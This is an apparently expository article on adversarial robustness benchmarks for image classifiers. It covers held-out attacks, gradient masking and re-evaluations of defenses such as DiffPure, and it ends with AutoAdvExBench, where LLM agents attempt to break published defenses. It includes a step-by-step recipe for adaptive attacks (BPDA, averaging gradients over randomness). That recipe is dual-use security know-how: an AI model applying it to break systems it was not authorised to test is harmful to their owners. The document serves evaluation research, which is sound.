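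To check that LPIPS tracks human vision, researchers showed online workers pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on seven types of attack at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with activations from a small network called AlexNet, correlated closely with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94).

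The table gives accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-50 networks. The L2 budget is 1, twice the usual value, and the union column covers the four attacks to its left.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 only | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, worst loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
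| PAT, its own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The model trained against L∞ attacks resists them on almost half the images, but its accuracy falls to 1% when the attacker can also bend or recolour the images. PAT using the model's own activations matched the union accuracy of worst-loss training on all four attacks, in a quarter of the training time and without training on any of those attacks. The version using AlexNet had union accuracy six points higher than that, but its clean accuracy was eleven points lower. Both versions are much less accurate under L∞ attacks than the L∞-trained model.

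On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT reached 32.5% against the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

These attacks were new to the PAT models but close to the training attack. Nearly every ImageNet-100 image vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks was also vulnerable to LPA, so PAT had already trained on similarly effective changes. LPA reduced the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 9.8%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing.

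### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attack types, since 30% may be excellent against one attack and poor against another. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compare each score with what a specialist achieves. Their *competitiveness ratio* (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\,\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

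K is the set of attacks, acc(h, P) is model h's accuracy under attack P, and acc*(P) is the best accuracy any model could reach under P. Nobody knows this best value, so the benchmark uses the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on P, averaged over three training runs.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, models trained against a single attack and tested on that same attack scored 49.0% for L∞, 47.8% for L2, 53.9% for StAdv and 65.0% for ReColor.

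| Model | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | CR, average | CR, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 100 | 40.2 | 8.9 | 83.8 | 58.2 | 8.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 58.6 | 69.7 | 119.7 | 103.8 | 87.9 | 58.6 |

A ratio can exceed 100 because the specialist is not the best possible model. Some leaderboard entries also use larger networks or more data than the specialists, which raises their ratios.

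Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types: L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColor, elastic, two JPEG attacks and a perceptual attack. They used 20 strengths of each type, making 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations in total. To save time, they ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for L1, L2 and L∞.

The best average ratio was 67.76, for a model trained on three norms with learned noise and extra data. A model trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44. The learned-noise method without extra data came third at 63.54. Extra data therefore added about four points to the leading method's ratio, more than the gap between the top three-norm model and the L2-only model.

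The best worst-case ratio among the 16 models was 3.30, which means that some attack reduced the model with that ratio to at most 3.3% accuracy. Random guessing would get 10%, so all 16 models did worse than guessing under at least one attack.

The range of attack strengths is part of the explanation. The L∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and the L2 attacks go up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. The leader had trained on only 16 of the 181 test conditions (the 180 attacks plus clean images). Failing at several times the training budget is less serious than failing against a new type of attack at a modest strength.

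New attack types were also a problem. Averaged over attack strengths, the best ratio any model achieved was 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv.

The benchmark also reports a *stability constant*, which compares attacks used in training with other attacks of similar difficulty. It is the largest change in accuracy divided by the difference in difficulty. That difference can be close to zero, which may be why the values run from 1.75 to 5,823. The values are hard to interpret, and Dai and colleagues advise comparing them only between models trained on the same attacks.

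### Larger networks, longer training and more data

Because the leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks. They ran each setting three times and tested the networks with somewhat weaker attacks.

The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whether training used L∞, L2, perceptual or combined attacks. After L∞ training, ResNet-101 had much better clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower ratio, which suggests that large networks fit the training attack more closely.

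Longer training raised the average ratio and lowered the worst-case ratio. An untrained network is about 10% accurate under any attack, which is chance level. During training on L∞ attacks, its accuracy under the worst attack soon falls towards zero. Elastic attacks caused the decline in models trained on perceptual attacks, and adding elastic attacks to the training hardly changed the pattern.

Adding a million synthetic images to the training data clearly raised the average ratio for every type of training. The worst-case ratio barely changed after L∞ or perceptual training, fell after L2 training and rose after training on three norms. The extra data made perceptually trained models noticeably worse against StAdv and ReColor. One of these models had an average ratio of 69.14, higher than the leaderboard's best, but it was tested with weaker attacks, so the comparison is unreliable.

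The leaderboard figures here are those of 2023. Dai and colleagues planned to add new defenses and stronger attacks to it.

### ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA tests models against attacks that developers are asked to leave out of training. For the first version, described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on ImageNet-100. Their summary score averages results for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor (striped noise) attacks. For each attack, they add up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divide by the total for specialists, a calculation similar to the competitiveness ratio.

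The scores below are for models trained against L∞ attacks with increasing budgets, in levels out of 255.

| Training budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under L∞ | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Score under the six held-out attacks | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

The L∞ score and the held-out score both rose up to a budget of 4. Between 4 and 16, the L∞ score gained another 17 points while the held-out score lost almost five, so choosing a model by its L∞ score alone would have meant choosing the one that generalizes worse. Training on L2 attacks gave a better held-out score, 50.7 at best. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together raised it only to 50.9 and required twice the computation.

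Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of their 2019 paper. The new version has 19 attacks, and its main score is the plain average accuracy under eight of them, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new attacks include one that overlays rings like wood grain on the image and one that pixelates blocks of it.

They again recommend L2 training over L∞ training as a baseline. A ResNet-50 scored 13.9% after L2 training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 1.6% after ordinary training. But the L2 model's lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which it scored 39.7% and the L∞ model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averaged 10.2% and the L∞ model 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by four points, but the lead disappeared when both models trained on a large set of generated images.

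The choice of network mattered at least as much. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, scored 19.2% on the held-out attacks and 0.0% under L∞. A vision transformer trained against L∞ attacks scored 25.8%, compared with 7.9% for a ResNet-50 with the same training budget. Much of this resistance therefore comes from architecture and pretraining, and a standard L∞ test does not detect it.

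The benchmark also provides an outside test of PAT. On a 100-class version, PAT scored 26.2%, 3.6 points above the best norm-trained model's 22.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported a lead of about 15 points in average accuracy against unseen attacks on ImageNet-100. PAT's lead was clearly smaller on a set of attacks that its inventors did not choose, but the attack strengths and training runs also differed, so the drop has several possible causes. Adding *variation regularization*, which penalises a model for giving different outputs to different attacked versions of an image, raised PAT's score to 29.5%.

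Results for multi-norm training are harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues report that a learned-noise model scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, up from 21.4% for the best single-norm model. But elsewhere in the paper, an L2-trained network of the same architecture scores 45.8%, which would reduce the gain from about 30 points to about five.

### How well the standard score predicts the others

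If models that do better on the usual test also do better against held-out attacks, a leaderboard such as RobustBench is still a useful guide. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checked this on 706 models, 187 of them from RobustBench or other published work. It tested each model under its training threat model and six others. For CIFAR-10 models trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the OODRobustBench website lists the six others as L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 0.5, StAdv, ReColor and two perceptual attacks.

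For each held-out attack, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy from its standard score. R², the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, was above 0.7 for attacks with a larger budget or a different norm. The fit was also good for ReColor, but for CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞, R² was close to zero for StAdv and LPA. A model's place in the usual ranking therefore helps predict its robustness to other norms, but is almost no help in predicting its robustness to spatial or perceptual attacks.

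The differences can be large for individual models. The figures are accuracies (%) of CIFAR-10 models, and the last column is the average over all six held-out attacks.

| Model | Standard L∞ test | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the standard test | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| Combination of two networks (AS) | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| Hypersphere embedding (HE) | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 26.5 |

HE and TRADES differ by about one point on the standard test but by almost 20 points on the held-out attacks. In a ranking that also counts performance on altered datasets, HE rises from 70th place to third. The benchmark cannot rule out gradient masking as a cause of such jumps, because StAdv, ReColor and the perceptual attacks all depend on gradients and it includes no gradient-free versions of them.

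Li and colleagues extend the fitted line to a perfect standard score to forecast the best that current methods could do. For L∞ models on CIFAR-10, they predict 52% on the held-out attacks. That is a long extrapolation, since their best model has a standard score of 70.7%, and a straight line fits some of the six attacks poorly. HE and AS are already well above the trend.

Larger networks did better on held-out attacks in this study, though by much less than their standard scores predicted. Dai and colleagues found that larger ResNets did worse. The studies used different networks, attacks and attack strengths, but in both, a larger network helped less against new attacks than its results on familiar ones would suggest.

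Li and colleagues tested only one model trained on several norms, and that training did not help. The model combined multi steepest descent with a method for generalizing across attacks and averaged 26.1%, compared with 27.9% for plain L∞ training on the same architecture.

### Attackers who know less

All these tests are white-box. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) studied how well adversarial training protects a model when attackers prepare their images on a substitute network that may differ from the target.

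The study used three two-class tasks: bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. Each task had 240 target models, covering every combination of two image sources (Bing and Google), three architectures, four class balances and ten training strategies. The study tested these models with seven attacks, prepared on 24 ordinary substitute models per task, and six simple edits such as blur and noise. This gave 129,600 evaluations, which the paper rounds to "over 130k".

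The main measure is the *attack mitigation rate*:

$$\mathrm{AMR}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adv}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. AMR is the percentage by which the change in training reduces the ASR. If the ASR falls from 50% to 20%, the AMR is 60%. If the ASR rises from 2% to 3%, the AMR is −50%, although the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred.

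The AMR was negative in 20.53% of assessments, meaning that the specially trained model was easier to attack than the ordinary one. In 72.5% of these cases, the attack had originally succeeded on at most a fifth of the images. Only about 3% involved attacks with an original success rate above 60%, and the average AMR in those cases was between −5% and −2.7%. Against strong attacks, the best strategy, which generates new attacks during training and gradually strengthens them, often prevented more than 60% of the successes.

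Marchiori and colleagues also link failures to mismatches between the substitute and target models. Pairs that differed in image source, architecture and class balance account for 28.7% of the failures, but they make up a quarter of all pairs (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), so their failure rate is only slightly above average. Failures were clearly rarer when all three matched, with about 4% of the pairs accounting for 1.6% of the failures.

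The results apply only loosely to adversarial training as most robustness papers use it. Most of the nine strategies mixed 80% clean images with 20% altered in advance, instead of attacking the current model at every step. Three used only noise or simple edits, and these produced 38% of the failures. The attackers were also limited because they prepared images only on ordinary networks, the weaker kind of substitute in the test by Mądry and colleagues. The study therefore gives practical evidence about light forms of adversarial training against moderately informed attackers, but it doesn't show how a PGD-trained model would do.

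### Average or worst case

Models can rank differently on average and worst-case scores. On MultiRobustBench, the three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth on average, and they have the lowest clean accuracy of all 16 models.

The argument for the worst case is that if a model resists eight types of attack and fails completely against the ninth, an attacker who knows this will use the ninth. An average also depends on which attacks are included. Three of the nine types on MultiRobustBench are norm attacks and two are JPEG attacks, so a model can score well while failing against every attack that bends the image. The comparison of L2 and L∞ training on ImageNet shows how a single attack can decide an average.

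Supporters of averages can reply that not every attacker knows the model's weak point or has the means to exploit it. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the attacks a deployed system will meet as a random draw from a varied population. An average is the right measure in that case if its weights are realistic. Averages are also more useful for tracking progress while all models do badly. The three best worst-case ratios are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and differences that small give developers little guidance. One extremely hard attack can also determine every model's worst-case score. The competitiveness ratio reduces this problem by dividing by a specialist's accuracy, but doesn't remove it.

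The worst-case score is the relevant one for a claim that a system is secure against someone determined to break it, as long as the attacks leave the image recognizable. An average better suits a claim about general progress or about attackers who don't adapt. Neither is very informative without the separate score for each attack, because the benchmarks weight all attack types equally, unlike real attackers.

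### The list is always finite

Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many attacks leave an image's class unchanged, and Kang and colleagues state that their attacks are not exhaustive. LPA, for example, succeeded on images that had withstood both L2 and spatial attacks, and it reduced the accuracy of the model trained on all four CIFAR-10 attacks from 21.4% to 1.1%.

Attacks also stop being held out once developers know them. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve eight of their attacks for the main score and offer the other eleven for tuning, but nothing prevents developers from training on the eight. Even a team that doesn't train on them partly fits its method to them if it tries many methods and publishes the one with the best score.

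The worst-case accuracy over a list of attacks is therefore only an upper bound. The average accuracy is not even an upper bound, since adding a new attack may raise or lower it.

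## Attacks designed by outsiders against one defence

Held-out attacks are new to a model but not designed for it. An adaptive attacker reads the defence's code, works out why standard attacks fail, and designs an attack that avoids that problem.

Straightforward adversarial training typically lost two to five points when AutoAttack replaced its developers' tests. Defenses that rely on other methods have done far worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write that empirical defenses with similar components and claims of high robustness have all been broken, except those that use adversarial training.

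### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Most attacks rely on the gradient pointing towards a nearby image that the model gets wrong. With gradient masking, such images exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a pixel from 119 to 121 then changes the classifier's input from 112 to 128. But the gradient at 119 is zero, because a tiny change there doesn't alter the rounded value, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

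Randomness can have the same effect, since the gradient from one run depends on that run's noise and may be useless on the next. In defenses that process an image in many steps, the gradient can vanish or explode during backpropagation. Masking can also occur without an obvious cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models with a convolutional network placed in front of the classifier, although every operation in them is differentiable.

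Evaluators look for several signs:

- **Attacks with less information do better.** Square Attack, or images prepared on a different model, should not beat a direct gradient attack.
- **The loss surface is jagged.** The evaluator picks one direction that leads to a successful altered image and another at right angles to it, and plots the loss over that plane. Spikes and pits mean that gradient steps will get stuck.
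- **The attack misses planted targets.** The evaluator replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every image has a successful altered version nearby, then runs the paper's own attack. Any image it misses shows that the attack is too weak.
- **The attack stops before it has converged.** One measure of this is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

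Here x is the original image and xᵏ is the attacked image after k steps. The formula estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it kept rising at the rate given by the gradient. The value is near zero when the attack has converged. A large value means the attack stopped where the gradient still indicated room for improvement, usually because the loss surface is too irregular to follow.

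### How to build an adaptive attack

The tools for getting past masked gradients are mostly standard by now. An evaluator typically works through these steps:

1. **Study the defense.** Get the code running, then switch components off one at a time to see which of them stops the attack.
2. **Replace the part that blocks gradients.** BPDA, the technique that exposed MeanSparse, can compute gradients as if the rounding did nothing. The attack can then see that a brighter pixel would help, and it pushes 119 up to 121. Another option is to attack a simplified model and try the resulting images on the real one.
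3. **Average over the randomness.** Run the defense several times on the same image and use the mean gradient. The usual name for this is *expectation over transformation* (EOT).
4. **Choose a loss that fits.** For a very confident model, a loss based on the gap between logits, such as DLR, may work better than cross-entropy. If the defense also rejects suspicious images, the loss has to reward getting past that check too.
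5. **Verify the result.** Save the altered images, then use a separate program to check the budget and run the unmodified defense on them.

The averaged gradient in step 3 is

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta;\,r_i),\,y\big)$$

where each rᵢ is a fresh random draw. With 20 draws, the random error in the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), but every attack step costs 20 times as much. Evaluations that save on draws therefore tend to overstate robustness.

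### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set the pattern for these attacks in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that they broke eight defenses. Many image defenses of that period scored well against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them.

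Authors can test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but the results are weak evidence of robustness unless the attacks are good. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that these defenses had already undergone adaptive tests. One of them, k-winners-take-all, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, and its best known robust accuracy is now 7.4%. Another, ME-Net, produced gradients that looked meaningful to people, but it had little robustness.

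Re-evaluations tend to cover several defenses at once because, according to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution. Published attack papers therefore focus on failures that many defenses share. Outsiders may never attack a defense with an unusual design, which would leave its original score unchallenged.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), by Weili Nie and colleagues, introduced DiffPure, which cleans each image before an ordinary classifier sees it. It first adds random noise,

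$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z$$

where z is Gaussian noise and α sets how much of the image x remains. The noise drowns out the attacker's small changes. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, then removes the noise in dozens of small steps. The purified image should look like the original without the attack.

DiffPure reported 70.64% and 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Those results would have put it near the top of the leaderboard without any adversarial training. DiffPure also tested for gradient masking with Square Attack. Accuracy was 85.42%, higher than under AutoAttack, and the paper concluded that the defense was insensitive to masking.

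Computing the gradient exactly through dozens of purification steps took more memory than graphics processors had, so the developers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This was the weak point, because the method is exact in theory but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a version of the process with fewer steps. Under PGD with averaging, the defended model's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct gradients.

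They also found that AutoAttack was poorly suited to this test. With the better gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points higher than under averaged PGD. Accuracy fell further for other purifiers, from 75.59% to 24.06% for guided diffusion purification (GDMP) and from 47.18% to zero for DISCO, which uses a different kind of generative network. Previous tests of both had relied on BPDA, which does not account for how the purifier responds to the attack.

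Later groups found more faults in the attacks. *ADBM* (2024) objected that the shortened process gives only an approximate gradient, and that a rival evaluation with full gradients had used too few steps or too few random draws. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in every earlier implementation of the full gradient. In one, a widely used software library rounded the time steps, so the backward pass called the diffusion model at slightly different times than the forward pass.

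| Evaluation of DiffPure | What counts as a success for the attacker | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2022 | One purification | 70.64, 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | One purification | 46.84 |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | One purification | 46.88, 45.31 |
| *DiffBreak*, 2024 | One purification | 48.05 |
| *DiffBreak*, 2024 | Majority of ten purifications | 39.45 |
| *DiffBreak*, 2024 | Any of ten purifications | 17.19 |

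*DiffAttack* (2023) took a different approach, adding losses that push the image off course at each denoising step. The single-purification results after 2022 agree well, given that Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, which alone gives a margin of about six points either way. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.20%. A reasonable estimate is somewhere in the forties, about the same as the 44% of the PGD model from 2017.

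The last row of the table instead measures robustness to repeated attempts. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker who can resubmit an image gets another chance. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this risk. If each purification has a 90% chance of leading to the right label, an image survives ten independent tries only 35% of the time. The fall from 71% to the forties corrects an overestimate of robustness, while the further fall to 17% comes mainly from giving the attacker more attempts. Whether allowing those attempts is fair depends on the system. A login check can block a user after ten failures, but a spam filter usually can't.

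Taking a majority vote over the ten copies recovers much of the lost accuracy. Kassis and colleagues then broke the majority vote with an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, leaving at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their attack is limited by LPIPS, a perceptual distance, rather than the 8/255 budget, so it shows a weakness under a new threat model but doesn't test the original claim.

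The Square Attack check had not revealed any of this. Noise probably hampers Square Attack too, since the attack keeps or rejects each random change based on model outputs that vary from run to run. A high score under Square Attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized model is robust.

The choice of attack still decides comparisons in this field. Dou and colleagues' own purifier scores 75.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for an adversarially trained network of the same size. That 12-point lead disappears when the purifier is tested under averaged PGD, where it scores 62.13%. They use averaged PGD elsewhere in the paper because AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences.

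### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training and only one pass through the network. It combines three ideas:

- The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise.
- Separate small classifiers read the network's intermediate layers and make their own predictions.
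- A rule called CrossMax combines them. It shifts each layer's scores so that its top class has zero, then shifts each class's scores so that its highest value across layers is zero, and takes the third-highest value for each class. No single layer can then decide the outcome.

The paper reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, on CIFAR-100, a result five points above the best leaderboard model. As further evidence of robustness, it reported that starting from a blank image and following the model's gradients towards "cat" produced an image with cat-like features, as happens with models that really are robust.

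In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published an attack that brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce it, got inconsistent results and traced them to an error in the attack's code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Fort reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that Zhang agreed with this diagnosis and that Tramèr publicly apologised.

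As this episode shows, an attack that exceeds the threat model's budget can make a defense look much less robust than it is. The rule that an attack can only overestimate robustness applies only to attacks that stay within the threat model.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues still found a large drop in accuracy in their corrected evaluation. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attack usable gradients, and the images the attack produced also fooled the full defense. The table gives accuracy in %. Each attack adds to the one above it, except in the last row.

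| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Prepared on the model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

In a separate evaluation, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein built the second attack on APGD and reached 13.8% and 15.9%. Similar numbers from two groups using different methods are better evidence than one group's result, particularly after the earlier bug. The tests used only 100 images, but a fall of 51 points is too large for the small sample to matter much. There had also been warning signs, as the loss surface was full of spikes and the original attack found only 60% of the planted targets.

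Fort replied with a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own properly bounded attack. He tested a stronger version of the defence, which reads all 54 layers of its network, so his figure doesn't contradict the 13.6%. The outsiders had trained their own copies with the public code because the original paper's best models were never released. Their result therefore reflects both a new attack and retrained models, although their copies matched the AutoAttack scores in the public repository.

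Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and people mostly picked the same classes as the model, labelling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Two images chosen by the defender are weak evidence on their own, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases in about 7% of the test set for the leaderboard's top model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found recognisable features of the new class in only some of their own altered images.

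### TRADES runs that only look robust

Masking can also occur with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the same network on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. PGD and AutoAttack roughly agreed in some runs, but in others PGD made the model look far more robust than AutoAttack did.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
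|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Masked | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Researchers often use PGD to choose between models during training. Here they would pick the second model, which scores four points higher than the first under PGD but is in fact about half as robust.

The likely cause is the second term of the TRADES loss, which penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. The model can lower that penalty by making its predictions stable under attack, or by making its loss surface so rugged that the training attack no longer finds a difference. In the masked runs, FOSC rose sharply, and in some epochs the model was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. A few runs recovered on their own.

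How often masking occurs depends on the settings. The table shows how many runs out of ten were masked at a learning rate of 0.1. A run counts as masked if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs with β at 3 and batches of 128. The risk was higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. Li, Liang and colleagues suggest monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the images when it crosses a threshold.

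TRADES scores on RobustBench are fairly safe from gradient masking, because the benchmark's AutoAttack evaluation includes Square Attack, which detects it. Results based only on PGD are doubtful, particularly where a paper uses TRADES as the baseline or builds on its loss with a small β. A single run with gradient masking can create or hide a gain of several points.

### A claim from 2026: oscillatory predictive learning

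*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result is nearly three points above that of the leaderboard's top model, and the paper puts the training compute at about 1/358 of what that model needed.

Their network consists of artificial oscillators. Each internal feature is an arrow of fixed length that rotates over three time steps, pulled by the input and by neighbouring arrows. The neighbours are meant to pull a disturbed feature back into alignment. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then trains on ordinary labelled images. The arrows start in random positions, so the model is randomized and does not meet RobustBench's rules.

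The developers ran more tests than most. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 under L∞.

| Test | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 |
| AutoAttack's version for randomized models, 20 draws | 76.63 |
| Images prepared on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

In the last row, an attacker without access to the model did six points better than one with full access. This is worrying because direct attacks normally do much better, as they did on the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues. The same reversal appears under L2, where transferred images leave 78.52% accuracy and direct PGD leaves 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

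The defence's developers cite the Square Attack result as a sign that gradients are informative, as DiffPure's developers did in 2022. Given what happened to DiffPure, this is weak evidence. On the developers' own numbers, the best available upper bound on robust accuracy is 70.59%, already below the leaderboard's 73.71%, and counting only the images that survive every test would probably lower it further.

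In their tables, a version without randomness scored 76.81%, and outsiders could run the full standard AutoAttack on it. The results are also fragile. Giving each arrow four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, though the five runs behind the headline figure varied by less than a point.

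The paper reports only the developers' own tests. They did not attack a simplified copy of the model with the suspect component replaced, which is how the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" was broken. The code is public, so another group could try this. Until one does, the 76.63% figure remains the developers' claim, and their own transfer test already undermines it.

### Can anyone attack the rest?

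Outsiders need working code to attack a defense, and AutoAdvExBench gives an idea of how rare such code is. Carlini and colleagues wanted a large set of defenses for testing AI agents as attackers. They started with 612,495 papers from ten years, used a simple text classifier to narrow them to about 10,000 on adversarial examples, and used GPT-4o to pick out 1,652 that might propose defenses. They then sorted these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough to need different attacks. The many variants of adversarial training count only once or a few times, because the same attack works on all of them.

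Carlini and colleagues got 46 of those 211 running, or 22%. Most of the rest failed within a few hours because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing and training the model. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. But for most of these defenses, an outsider would have to rebuild the software before attacking them, so the published numbers are likely to remain unchecked.

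The benchmark combines 51 implementations from the 46 papers with 24 cleaned-up defenses from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. It has to run the model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then build that into a full iterative attack. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy.

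In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, found a useful gradient step for 13 and broke 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

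The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, has higher scores.

| Attacker | Real defenses broken, % | Course defenses broken, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

These models are more than a year old, so their scores are at most a lower bound on what agents can do now. The 63% of real defenses that survived have not been shown to be robust, because a defense also survives when the agent can't run its code.

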